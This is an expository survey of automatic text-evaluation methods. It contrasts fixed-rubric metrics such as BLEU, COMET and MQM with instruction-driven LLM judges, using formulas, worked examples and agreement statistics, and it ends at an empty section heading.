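# Instruction-driven LLM evaluators versus fixed-rubric evaluation metrics

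## Fixed-rubric metrics, instruction-driven evaluators and what replacement means

Automatic evaluation of generated text uses a program to score what another program has written, such as a summary, translation, chat reply or medical answer. Developers use the scores to compare systems and to decide whether a change has helped. The usual standard is human judgment, which takes time to collect. In *ROUGE* (2004), Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, a series of comparisons of summarization systems, would take more than 3,000 hours.

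Programs that do this scoring fall into two kinds, which differ in when someone sets the standard of quality. The designers of a fixed-rubric metric set its standard before the metric is given a task, using a formula, the trained weights of a neural network, or a list of errors with a penalty for each. An instruction-driven evaluator, commonly called an "LLM judge", is a large language model (LLM) that takes its standard from ordinary text supplied at the time of use, such as a request to rate how clearly a letter explains a diagnosis. The text may be a single sentence or a rubric, which is a written set of criteria that often describes what earns each score.

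In *GPTScore*, Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023) write evaluation as y = f(h, a, S), where h is the text under evaluation, a is the quality to judge, and S is any extra material, such as a source document or a reference (a human-written text for comparison). In a fixed-rubric metric, a is constant and the user supplies only h and S. In an instruction-driven evaluator, the user also supplies a, and can change what is judged by changing its wording.

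Unigram F1, one of the simplest fixed-rubric metrics, counts the single words that a candidate text shares with a reference. Precision is the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the candidate, and F1 is their harmonic mean. Suppose the reference is "The river flooded on Monday and two bridges closed." Candidate A is "The river flooded on Monday and two bridges were closed," and candidate B is "Water covered the roads, so people could not cross." Nine of A's ten words are in the reference, and A contains all nine reference words, so its F1 is 2 × 0.9 × 1 / 1.9, or 0.95. B shares only "the" with the reference, so its precision and recall are both one ninth and its F1 is 0.11.

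Those numbers stay the same whatever the sentence is for. An evaluator instructed to judge how well each sentence tells a six-year-old what happened should favour B, which gives a cause and its effect on people in short everyday words, while A gives a date and a count of closures. If the instruction is instead to judge the sentences as traffic notices, the evaluator should favour A, since B leaves out the day and the bridges.

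A user of unigram F1 can steer it only by writing a new reference. If the reference were a child's version of the news, B might well score higher. Lin made the same point about summaries, noting that whoever controls the pool of references can design evaluations that focus on different aspects. But a person has to write those references for every input, and the metric still measures closeness to a reference.

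### Four forms of fixed-rubric metric

**Word and character overlap.** The best-known overlap metric comes from machine translation. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, started from the premise that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. BLEU measures closeness with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4 it takes the share of the candidate's n-grams that occur in a reference. Plain precision has an obvious hole: the candidate "the the the the the the the" would score 7/7 against "The cat is on the mat." BLEU therefore clips each count at the largest number of times the n-gram occurs in any single reference, which cuts that score to 2/7. It then combines the four precisions p₁ to p₄ in a geometric mean and multiplies by a brevity penalty, BP:

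BLEU = BP × exp(¼ log p₁ + ¼ log p₂ + ¼ log p₃ + ¼ log p₄)

BP is 1 when the candidate text is longer than the reference text and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the candidate's length and r is the reference's. The penalty is needed because a two-word candidate such as "of the" could have perfect precision. In the river example, A has precisions of 9/10, 7/9, 6/8 and 5/7 and a BLEU of 0.78. B shares no two-word run with the reference, so its two-word precision is zero, which makes its BLEU zero.

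A BLEU score means little by itself. Papineni and colleagues report that the same human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two.

ROUGE is Lin's family of metrics for summaries. ROUGE-N divides the number of matching n-grams by the number in the reference rather than the candidate, so it measures recall, or how much of the reference the summary covers. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares one word pair with the reference, but their ROUGE-L scores are 0.75 and 0.5. A third overlap metric, chrF, compares runs of characters, so "closing" earns partial credit against "closed".

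All of these metrics can give a high score to a sentence that reverses a fact. "The river flooded on Monday and two bridges opened" has a unigram F1 of 0.89 against the river reference, far above B's score.

**Embedding similarity.** Overlap metrics also misjudge paraphrases. In an example from *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore replaces exact matching with similarity between embeddings. A pretrained network computes an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for each token (a word or word piece) in both texts, taking the surrounding sentence into account. For each token in the reference, the metric finds the most similar token in the candidate by cosine similarity, and the average of these highest similarities is recall. The same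 search from candidate to reference gives precision, and F1 combines the two. Users can weight rare words more heavily.

Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues rescale them. They compute a baseline b from a million random sentence pairs and report (score − b)/(1 − b), which makes the scores easier to read without changing the rankings. On the river sentences, BERTScore could give B credit for the relation between "water" and "flooded", but it has no input for the reader's age.

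A metric trained by regression learns to predict the scores that human raters gave to earlier texts. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) feeds the source sentence, the machine translation and the reference through a multilingual network, which turns each into a vector. It joins the translation and reference vectors to products and differences that compare the translation with the source and with the reference. A small network maps the result to one number, and training reduces the squared error between that number and the human score. A reference-free version leaves the reference out of the input (*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, 2024).

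The training labels determine what such a metric measures. Rei and colleagues trained one COMET model on how much editing each translation had needed, a second on translators' error annotations of customer-support chats, and a third, with a different training objective, on which of two translations raters had scored higher. These are three different standards of quality, and switching between them requires new labels and another training run.

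*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent fixed-rubric metric, MetricX-25, which is built from a language model. It counts as fixed-rubric because the definition depends on when the rubric is set, whether or not the metric uses a language model. The team converted Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, into a network that outputs a single number, and trained it on a decade of human translation ratings. The input includes a label that selects between two types of human score, both of which the model learned to predict in training. Adding a preamble with instructions on the assessment task did not improve performance, except perhaps in the first few steps of training.

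**Standing error schemes.** Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, differs from the other forms in that a person usually applies it. In the version that Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, set out, professional translators read each segment (usually a sentence) in its document and highlight up to five errors. They give each error a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a severity. A minor error costs 1 point and a major error 5. There are two exceptions: minor punctuation errors cost 0.1, and a segment too garbled for anyone to isolate its errors costs 25. The segment's score is the sum, from 0 for a clean translation to 25 for the worst, averaged over annotators. Other work writes the same penalties as −1 and −5, as do Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*

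Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for major errors by holding the minor weight at 1 and trying major weights from 1 to 10. They kept 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking of systems and the power to tell systems apart. It is a good weight for ranking general-purpose translation systems, but it does not measure how much a given error would matter to a given reader.

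Other teams use different weights. Rei and colleagues' version assigns a penalty of 10 to a critical error. *LQM* (2026) assigns 25 and divides the total penalty by the length of the translation in words. A 20-word translation with one major and two minor errors has a penalty of 7 under Freitag and colleagues' scheme and a score of 65 out of 100 under LQM. The term "MQM score" therefore covers several formulas, and readers comparing two papers need to check that both used the same one.

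### Cases in the middle

Several well-known evaluators have features of both kinds. UniEval, introduced in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022), turns each quality into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" The score is the probability that the model answers "Yes", divided by the summed probabilities of "Yes" and "No". For summaries, the questions cover four set dimensions (coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance), and Zhong and colleagues trained the model on each with 30,000 artificial examples. They made incoherent summaries, for instance, by swapping in a sentence from a similar summary, and disfluent ones by repeating, deleting or shuffling a stretch of words. Most of the standard is therefore in the training data, although the questions resemble instructions and a user can write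 new ones.

Even a fixed set of dimensions can show problems that a single similarity score hides. Zhong and colleagues present a machine summary of a news story about the footballer Harry Kane whose sentences read well individually but are not coherent together. The summary scores 0.44 on ROUGE-1 and 0.24 on BERTScore. UniEval gives it 0.92 for fluency and 0.04 for coherence, and human experts gave it 1.00 and 0.00 on the same scale. This is only one example, and it was chosen by UniEval's developers.

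Researchers can also give a language model an existing rubric as text, which changes the annotator but not the standard. GEMBA-MQM, which Zhan and colleagues adapt, puts the MQM guidelines and three worked examples into the prompt. The model marks errors and their severity, and a fixed rule adds up the penalties. *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) similarly applies MQM weights to errors marked by a model.

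That holds only as long as the rule computes the total. In *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* (2026), the prompt told the judges to start from 100 and penalise major errors more than minor ones, but set no amounts. The paper warns against reading the resulting score as an MQM penalty sum, and separately reports a score calculated with fixed weights of 0, 1 and 5 for neutral, minor and major errors. The same list of errors can thus lead to two scores, one calculated with a formula and one based on how the model weighs the errors.

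A task rubric is a description of quality that a team writes once and supplies with every input. *SemScore* (2024) reproduces one in the style of G-Eval, a widely used prompting method. The rubric describes four grades of overall quality, from 1 for a valid and satisfying response to 4 for an irrelevant or invalid one, and the model chooses among them. The evaluator is instruction-driven because the model reads these descriptions at the time of use. But the rubric is as general as any fixed metric, since the same four descriptions apply to a recipe and to a legal summary. A survey of the field, *The Rules of the Game* (2026), describes the rubric as the standard and the LLM judge as the evaluator, either of which can change without the other.

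An instance-specific rubric differs most from a fixed one because an expert or another model writes it for a single prompt. *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (2024) comes close to this. It gives a model three sample rubrics and one stated preference, then prompts it to write a new rubric for testing whether a response fits that preference.

Rubrics of this sort usually consist of separate items. *The Rules of the Game* gives the common scoring formula, in which a judge assigns each item j a mark c between 0 and 1 and each item has a weight w:

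S = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

For the six-year-old, a rubric for the river sentences might check whether a sentence shows how the flood affected people (weight 3), uses words the child knows (2) and names the day (1). If a judge passes both sentences on vocabulary, B scores 5/6, or 0.83, and A scores 3/6, or 0.50. A rubric for the traffic notice might check whether a sentence reports two closed bridges (3), names the day (2) and gives the cause (1). With this rubric, A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.17. The formula is as mechanical as BLEU's, and the ranking reversed only because the items and their weights changed.

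Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, sort rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric gives one overall verdict, as in MT-Bench, a test of chat models. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and they put G-Eval in this group. An atomic rubric turns each criterion into a yes-or-no statement, as in HealthBench, a benchmark of medical answers. This division is independent of the one between fixed-rubric metrics and instruction-driven evaluators. MQM is finely divided and fixed, while an instruction to judge whether a text is suitable for a child is holistic and new.

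| Evaluator | Where the standard sits | What a user must change to get another standard |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE, chrF | A counting formula | The formula; new references only shift the target |
| BERTScore | A similarity formula over pretrained embeddings | The formula or the network; new references only shift the target |
| COMET, MetricX-25 | Trained weights | The human scores, followed by new training |
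| MQM with human annotators | An error list and its penalties | The guidelines and weights |
| UniEval | Set questions and the training behind them | The question, and for reliable results probably the training data |
| GEMBA-MQM | MQM guidelines in the prompt, plus a fixed sum | The prompt and the sum |
| Task rubric in a prompt | Text shared by every input | The text |
| Instance-specific rubric | Text written for one prompt | Nothing extra; each prompt has its own |

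### Three senses of "replace"

The proposal to replace fixed-rubric metrics with instruction-driven evaluators can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Replacement can mean that a team stops running a metric such as BLEU or COMET and runs a language model instead. The natural test is whether the model or the metric comes closer to the same human ratings. GEMBA-MQM is a candidate for this kind of replacement, and it leaves the MQM standard unchanged.

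Replacement can also mean giving up the standing rubric, so that a team writes down what the task at hand requires instead of using a general list of qualities. This does not need a language model, since an editor could give the new instruction to human raters. To test this kind of replacement, researchers need cases where the general standard conflicts with the purpose of the task, as it does for the six-year-old. An experiment in which a judge beats BLEU at predicting MQM scores cannot test it, because the experiment counts any departure from MQM as an error, even when the task calls for one.

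The third is replacing the human raters, an ambition much older than language models. Papineni and colleagues called BLEU an "understudy" and meant it to stand in for skilled judges when developers need quick or frequent evaluations, leaving other evaluations to the judges. Dropping raters altogether is a stronger proposal, and it requires deciding which raters an evaluator should match. Freitag and colleagues compared ten sets of English-to-German translations from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), three of them by human translators. One of the human translations came last in the conference's own ratings but third, behind the other two, when professional translators applied MQM, so no evaluator could have agreed with both sets of ratings.

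A product can replace an evaluation's raters without replacing its rubric, or the reverse. A company that swaps its translators' MQM annotations for errors marked by a model under the same guidelines has replaced the raters and kept the fixed rubric. If it instead keeps the translators but asks them to judge each leaflet by whether a patient could follow it, it has replaced the rubric.

### Measuring agreement

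Researchers test an evaluator by comparing its scores with human ones, a procedure known as meta-evaluation. The statistics they use answer slightly different questions.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman correlation does the same for ranks, so it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. If raters give four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4 and an evaluator gives them 1, 2, 3 and 10, Spearman is 1 and Pearson is 0.89.

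Kendall correlation is the number of text pairs that the evaluator and the raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Versions differ in how they treat ties. In the one that Rei and colleagues use, a tie in the metric's scores counts against the metric. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the evaluator puts in the same order as the raters. Four texts make six pairs, and an evaluator that gets five of them right has a pairwise accuracy of 0.83 and a Kendall correlation of 0.67.

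Recent translation work refines pairwise accuracy in two ways. The first calibrates it for ties, which matter because many translations have no errors and so share a score. The second, soft pairwise accuracy, compares confidence as well as order. For each pair of systems, researchers compute a p-value for the claim that one is better, once from the human scores and once from the metric's scores. They subtract the gap between the two p-values from 1 and average the results over all pairs. It therefore lowers the result if an evaluator's scores show a clear difference between two systems but the human scores do not.

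Cohen's kappa suits verdicts in categories, such as pass and fail. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (observed − chance)/(1 − chance). If a judge and a doctor each pass 90% of answers and agree on 85% of them, kappa is only 0.17, because chance alone would produce 82% agreement.

These figures also depend on the level at which researchers compute them. At the system level, they average each generator's scores over a whole test set and check whether the evaluator ranks the generators as people do. At the segment level, they check whether it correctly ranks individual outputs for the same input. Fu and colleagues, for example, compute a correlation for each source text and average the results. They also describe a pooled version, which computes one correlation across the outputs for all inputs. A pooled correlation can be high partly because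 some inputs are easier than others, and both people and the evaluator give their outputs higher scores.

Crude metrics do much better at the system level. Lin tested ROUGE on system averages, and in one of the sets the average for each of 12 systems covered 149 summaries. Papineni and colleagues acknowledged that BLEU depends on averaging. In their example, a system writes the fluent phrase "East Asian economy", but all the references happen to have "economy of East Asia", so the longer n-grams fail to match. Over a large test set with references from several translators, such accidents affect every system alike and cancel out in the comparison, but they don't cancel out when someone has to accept or reject a single translation.

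## How an evaluator turns an instruction into a score

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. An instruction-driven evaluator derives its score from these probabilities. The instruction is part of the text given to the model, so changing the instruction changes the probabilities and, through them, the score.

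### The probability of the text itself

GPTScore, the evaluator that Fu and colleagues built, produces no verdict at all. It measures how likely a model would be to write the text under evaluation if an instruction had asked for a good one:

GPTScore(h | d, a, S) = Σₜ wₜ log p(hₜ | h₁ … hₜ₋₁, T(d, a, S))

Here d describes the generation task, a defines the criterion, S is the source or a reference, and T is a template that arranges all three into a prompt. The t-th token of the text is hₜ, and wₜ is its weight. Fu and colleagues weight all tokens equally. To score a summary for fluency, for instance, the evaluator receives the article with an instruction to write a fluent and grammatical summary, then computes the probability of each token in the summary being scored.

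Suppose a text has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. Their logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −0.69. If each token has a weight of 1, the score is the sum of the logarithms, −2.77, and every extra token lowers it. If each weight is instead 1 divided by the number of tokens, the score is the average, −0.92, and length alone doesn't lower it.

The instruction affects the score only indirectly, by changing the probability the model assigns to each word. A request to explain the flood to a six-year-old should raise the probability of "Water covered the roads" and lower that of a count of closed bridges. But anything else that makes a word improbable also lowers the score, so an accurate summary can lose points for containing an unusual surname. A model can also be a good assistant and still score text poorly. Fu and colleagues found in early 2023 that a GPT-3 model tuned on human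 feedback did worse than an earlier version in most of their settings.

### Ratings and their probabilities

In *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), the user writes a short introduction to the task and a criterion. For coherence, the criterion is that a summary should be well organised and build from sentence to sentence. The prompt ends with "Evaluation Steps:", and the model continues with a numbered list. The evaluator then adds this list, the article and the summary to the prompt, followed by a form with a line where the model enters a score.

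The generated steps can change the standard the user set. In the coherence example, the user's criterion is about organisation, but one step checks whether the summary covers the article's main topic and key points. Coverage belongs more to relevance, which the same benchmark rates separately. One printed version of the steps also contradicts itself by using a ten-point scale on which 5 is the top score. Anyone who lets a model write the steps should read them before using them.

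The simplest score would be the rating that the model writes. Liu, Iter and colleagues saw two problems with this. One digit, such as 3, often dominates, and models tend to write whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so many texts tie. G-Eval therefore multiplies each possible rating sᵢ by its probability and adds up the results:

score = Σᵢ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

If the ratings 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for one summary, its score is the weighted sum 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.1. A second summary with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 scores 3.9. The most likely rating is 4 for both, so only the weighted sum separates them.

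The probabilities of the ratings may add up to less than 1, because the model could also continue with some other token. If a tenth of the probability goes to other tokens, the first summary's ratings have probabilities of 0.18, 0.45 and 0.27, and the sum falls to 3.69. The version of the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides this sum by the total probability of the five ratings, which restores the 4.1, and then by the top rating, which gives 0.82.

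GPT-4 did not output token probabilities in 2023, so Liu, Iter and colleagues sampled 20 ratings for each text and used the frequency of each rating to estimate its probability. Sampling adds noise to the score. A single rating of the first summary has a standard deviation of 0.7, so an average of 20 has a standard error of about 0.16. With 20 samples each, the two summaries would be ranked in the wrong order roughly 15% of the time.

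### Splitting the text or the criterion

UniEval is trained on examples for each dimension and gets a continuous score from a yes-or-no question. *DecompEval* (Ke, Huang and colleagues, 2023) also gets a continuous score this way, but it uses FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow many kinds of instructions, without training it on human ratings of text.

DecompEval first asks its question about each sentence. To judge whether a three-sentence chat reply is coherent, it asks whether the first sentence is a coherent response and records "yes" if that answer is more probable than "no". It adds the question and answer to the prompt and moves to the next sentence. After the third, it asks about the whole reply and scores the answer as UniEval does. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. A reader can use the sentence-level answers to find a weak sentence, but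 a mistake in the first answer stays in the prompt for every later question.

This procedure splits the text but not the criterion, so what counts as "coherent" still depends on what the model learned in training. A rubric can divide the criterion into separate items. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software that gives the judge one item per call and combines the verdicts in code. Items can have negative weights, which subtract from the total but don't count towards the maximum. For example, a rubric for a medicine leaflet might have three items: the leaflet names the correct dose (weight 3), explains when to call a doctor (2), and recommends an unsafe drug combination (−4). A leaflet that does all three gets (3 + 2 − 4)/5, or 0.2. One that names the dose and recommends the combination but doesn't explain when to call a doctor gets −1/5, which the software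 raises to 0.

The judge may also answer that it cannot assess an item. Suppose a leaflet passes the dose item and recommends nothing unsafe, but the judge cannot assess its advice about doctors. With the same rubric wording, the score is 3/3, or 1.0, if the software drops that item, and 3/5, or 0.6, if it counts the item as zero.

### Choices that every user makes

A judge can score one text alone or compare two. The comparison prompt in *PopAlign* (2024) offers five verdicts, ranging from A being significantly better to B being significantly better, with a tie in the middle. In a comparison the judge doesn't need a fixed idea of what deserves a 3, but the verdict doesn't show whether either text is good. For each input, ten systems need ten scores but 45 pairwise comparisons, or 90 if the user runs each pair in both orders because many judges are sensitive to position. *Direct-Scoring NLG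 Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) combines the two formats. A model writes the best and worst summaries it can for a given criterion, then examples for the scores in between, and the judge compares a single candidate with them.

Another choice is whether to judge the criteria together or separately. *OpinSummEval* (2023) prompts ChatGPT to rate four dimensions at once, with each evaluated independently, and also runs G-Eval on one dimension at a time. When a model rates several dimensions in one response, it generates each later rating with the earlier ones in its context, so the instruction can't make the ratings truly independent. Separate calls can make them independent, but three judges and ten criteria then require 30 calls per text.

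The judge can also give reasons before its score, after it or not at all. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tested these options with the June 2023 version of ChatGPT. On the coherence of news summaries, the Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.34 when ChatGPT was told to give only a score, 0.46 when it could answer in any form, 0.56 when it was told to give a score and then explain it, and 0.64 when it was told to analyse the summary first. The order mattered less for other qualities, and for relevance, explaining afterwards did better than analysing first (0.51 to 0.44). Chiang and Lee recommend neither order over the other.

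The result for explaining afterwards is odd because a model writes from left to right, so the explanation comes too late to affect the score and only the request for it can have had an effect. Chiang and Lee suggest, but did not test, that the request leads the model towards ratings that are easier to explain, and that ratings closer to human ones are easier to explain. The open-ended prompt is a similar case, since most replies to it contained only a number, like the replies to the prompt that allowed only a number.

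They also tested G-Eval's generated steps, which raised the correlation on three of the four summary criteria and lowered it on fluency. In dialogue, the steps made no significant difference on three criteria but sharply lowered the correlation on the fourth, whether a reply uses the facts supplied to it. Chiang and Lee note that the steps often only paraphrase the criterion. In 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch still described the evidence on reasoning as mixed, and their software makes reasoning a configurable setting.

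Finally, the user can supply a reference answer. A good reference saves the judge from having to work out the right answer, but it also favours texts that resemble it. Some prompts have the model write its own reference. The PopAlign judge answers the question before it looks at the two candidates, and *HPSS* (2025), which searches for good combinations of prompt options, includes a model-written reference among those options. Such a reference adds no outside knowledge, so if the model is wrong about the answer, its reference will be wrong too.

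Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric collects techniques for making judges more reliable. It shuffles answer options to reduce position bias, has several judges vote to reduce inconsistency, and separates criteria so that they don't affect each other. It lets judges abstain when information is missing and requires them to explain every verdict so that people can audit it. It can also show a judge worked examples, with a balance of verdicts so that the judge doesn't become biased toward saying yes.

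Their own test suggests that the choice of model matters far more than worked examples or shuffling. Three judges rated 80 chatbot conversations on six criteria. With the default settings, Gemini-3-Flash matched the reference label exactly in 60.4% of decisions, GPT-5.4-nano in 51.0% and Llama-3.1-8B in 19.4%. Removing the worked examples changed these figures by −0.6, −2.7 and +2.1 percentage points, and removing the shuffling changed them by −0.4, −4.3 and +4.6. A vote among all three judges reached 57.1%, below Gemini alone. Each configuration ran only once, and a language model wrote both the conversations and the labels, so the small differences could be chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for the 41-point gap between the best and worst judge.

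### Training an evaluator to follow instructions

The evaluators above use a general model without further training. Other teams train a smaller model on examples that pair an instruction and a text with a verdict. The loss (the quantity that training is designed to reduce) and the source of the verdicts determine what the model learns.

Mehri and Shwartz (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Generative Models with Instruction Tuning*, gathered human judgments from eight datasets and turned them into 229,104 pairs in which one output was better than the other on some criterion. Their model, a version of BART with 140 million parameters, takes an instruction, a context and an output and returns a number r. The loss for a pair is

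L = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good))

If the better output gets 2 and the worse one gets 1, the loss is 0.31. Equal scores give 0.69, and the reverse order gives 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it, and no particular score means "acceptable". Mehri and Shwartz wrote several instructions for each criterion and kept the one that worked best. With a single wording per criterion, a model can learn to treat the instruction as a label without using its meaning.

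*X-Eval* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) turns existing human ratings into several kinds of training example. If raters gave two summaries of an article 4 and 2 for fluency, the team could make three examples from those ratings: scoring a summary, choosing the more fluent one, and deciding whether the first is fluent. With a third summary, they could add a ranking. Each example's instruction describes the task, defines the criterion and sets the form of the answer. The training set has 55,602 examples covering 14 criteria, and training raises the probability of the correct answer to each example.

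X-Eval's second stage of training adds the human ratings on other criteria to the prompt as sentences, such as "This sentence is consistent with the source." When a user evaluates a new text, these ratings don't exist, so X-Eval instead finds the criterion whose definition is most similar to the user's, answers a yes-or-no question about it, and adds the answer to the prompt before scoring the user's criterion. This should help when two qualities usually go together, as naturalness and engagingness do in dialogue, but it could mislead the evaluator about a reply that is natural but dull.

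In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained an evaluator on data from GPT-4 instead of human ratings. They wrote 50 rubrics, each describing what earns each score from 1 to 5. GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000 rubrics and wrote 20 user requests for each. For every request, it wrote five responses, one aimed at each score, with matching feedback, which made 100,000 examples. The score GPT-4 was aiming for is treated as the correct one. GPT-4 also wrote a reference answer worth a 5 for each request. The team kept the responses similar in length and the scores equal in number so that the model could not learn to prefer long answers or a particular score.

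Kim and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2 to write the feedback first and the score second. Training without the feedback lowered the smaller model's correlation with the intended scores from 0.86 to 0.67 on rubrics it had trained on. The models learn to predict the score as one more token, so if the correct score is 4, the loss is the same whether they put the remaining probability on 1 or on 5. COMET's squared error penalises a three-point miss nine times as heavily as a one-point miss.

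*TIGERScore* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) scores an output by listing its errors. Each entry gives the error's location and category, an explanation with a suggested correction, and a penalty between 0.5 and 5. The final score is the negative sum of the penalties. GPT-4 wrote the 42,484 training analyses, some for real outputs from more than 50 systems and others for outputs into which it had inserted errors. GPT-4 could see a reference when it analysed the real outputs, but TIGERScore works without one, so the team removed explanations that relied on a reference.

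TIGERScore reads the instruction that the generator had to follow, such as "Translate the following text from Chinese to English". This instruction doesn't contain an evaluation criterion. The developers chose three or four error categories for each type of task in advance, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology and style for translation. To keep the model from depending too much on these categories, they added examples in which GPT-4 made up categories to fit a particular instruction. A user can tell TIGERScore that the task was to write for a six-year-old, but the prompt has no place to request a judgment of vocabulary alone. Although TIGERScore looks like an LLM judge, it is therefore largely a fixed-rubric metric.

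Summing penalties also favours short texts. A long answer with eleven errors penalised 0.5 each scores −5.5, lower than a short, entirely wrong answer that counts as one error and scores −5. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Experts they asked to check the explanations found fault with 164 of 459.

### Evaluators that write criteria or reason at length

A model can write the criteria as well as the evaluation steps. One option in *HPSS* has the model write questions about the key points of the specific article being summarized. *AutoMetrics* (2025) gives a model a description of the task, the name and description of a metric, and examples of good and bad outputs, and the model writes what each score from 1 to 5 means. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a user who disagrees with some scores says so in a chat, and a model rewrites the whole scoring instruction, sometimes with records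 the user selected as examples. The system then rescores every record, so a complaint about one record can change the scores of all the others.

Criteria that a model invents on the spot may not be stable. In *Learned-Rule-Augmented Large Language Model Evaluators*, Meng and Mao (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model propose principles for grading school essays and then apply them. Across 600 responses, the principles varied widely and followed no common standard. Writing criteria first also lowered agreement with human graders, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that gives larger disagreements more weight. Kappa fell from 0.29 to 0.12 for this model, from 0.13 to 0.07 for a larger Qwen model, and from 0.09 to 0.06 for DeepSeek-V2.5.

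Their solution is to search for rules that reproduce human scores. Each rule set lists aspects, such as clarity, and describes how to score each one. The search starts from an empty set, adds aspects that a model has written, and later makes individual descriptions stricter or more lenient. At every step, a model applies the rules to texts that people have already scored. Monte Carlo tree search then spends more trials on branches whose rule sets produce scores closer to the human ones. With the learned rules in the prompt, the three kappas were 0.32, 0.16 and 0.30.

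Meng and Mao then trained the small Qwen model to reason with the rules, and called the result RuAE. It scores two texts at a time, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward, uses two formulas with equal weight. The order reward is 1 if the scores rank the texts as people did and −1 if not. The other measures distance from the human scores s*:

r_abs = Σᵢ (1 − 2|sᵢ − sᵢ*| / range)

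Suppose people gave two essays 4 and 2 on a scale with a range of 4. If RuAE gives them 5 and 3, each score is off by one, so r_abs is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the order reward is 1. If it gives both a 3, r_abs is still 1 because each score is again off by one, but the order reward is −1. Unlike the loss for Prometheus, this reward depends on how far off a score is. Neither formula includes the reasoning, so RuAE gets the same reward for correct scores whether or not its reasoning follows the rules.

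RuAE's kappa on the essays was 0.38, the highest in the comparison. But the method needs human scores for the task, and much of the appeal of instruction-driven evaluators is that they can work without them. RuAE's standard is still written in words, so users can read and edit it in a way they can't with COMET's weights.

Long reasoning did not by itself guarantee better scores. On news summaries, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a Spearman correlation of 0.52 with human ratings, while DeepSeek-V2.5 had 0.01 when the prompt simply requested a score. In the Qwen family, however, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had a lower correlation (0.19) than the ordinary model of the same size (0.55). The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a near-zero correlation may be due more to the prompt than to the model.

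### How much of the standard comes from the instruction

In every one of these designs, the user's text supplies only part of the standard.

| Evaluator | What the user's text supplies | What the weights, training data or code supply |
|---|---|---|
| GPTScore | Task and criterion | How probable each wording is, for any reason |
| G-Eval | Task and criterion | The evaluation steps and the meaning of each rating |
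| DecompEval | A yes-or-no question | What counts as a yes |
| Autorubric | Items and weights | Whether a text meets an item; how to treat abstentions |
| X-Eval | Task and definition of the criterion | Human raters' use of similar criteria |
| Prometheus | Rubric and reference answer | GPT-4's idea of a response at each score |
| TIGERScore | The generator's task | Error categories and the size of penalties |
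| RuAE | Task instruction | Rules fitted to human scores, and how to weigh them |

An evaluator can agree well with the expected scores while making little use of the criterion it has been given. Kim and colleagues trained a version of Prometheus without rubrics and measured its correlation with the scores that GPT-4 had aimed for. On rubrics from the training set, the correlation fell only from 0.86 to 0.84. On new rubrics, it fell from 0.85 to 0.75. Removing the reference answer lowered the correlations more, to 0.64 and 0.63. The rubric probably mattered less because GPT-4 wrote each request to suit its rubric and each reference answer to earn full marks, so the two together reveal most of what the rubric contains. Similarly, X-Eval without its instructions still had an average correlation of 0.40 with human ratings of whole dialogues on criteria outside its training, compared with 0.49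 when it had them.

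## Agreement with human ratings across text generation tasks

The easiest way to test an evaluator is to run it on texts that people have already rated. Much of this work uses two collections, SummEval and Topical-Chat. SummEval contains 1,600 machine-written summaries, one from each of 16 systems for each of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated the summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, according to *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026). The version of Topical-Chat used for testing evaluators has 60 conversations with six candidate replies to each. *Who can we trust?* (2026) still uses both, with SummEval as its primary benchmark and Topical-Chat as a check that its method also works for dialogue.

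### The 2023 case for replacement

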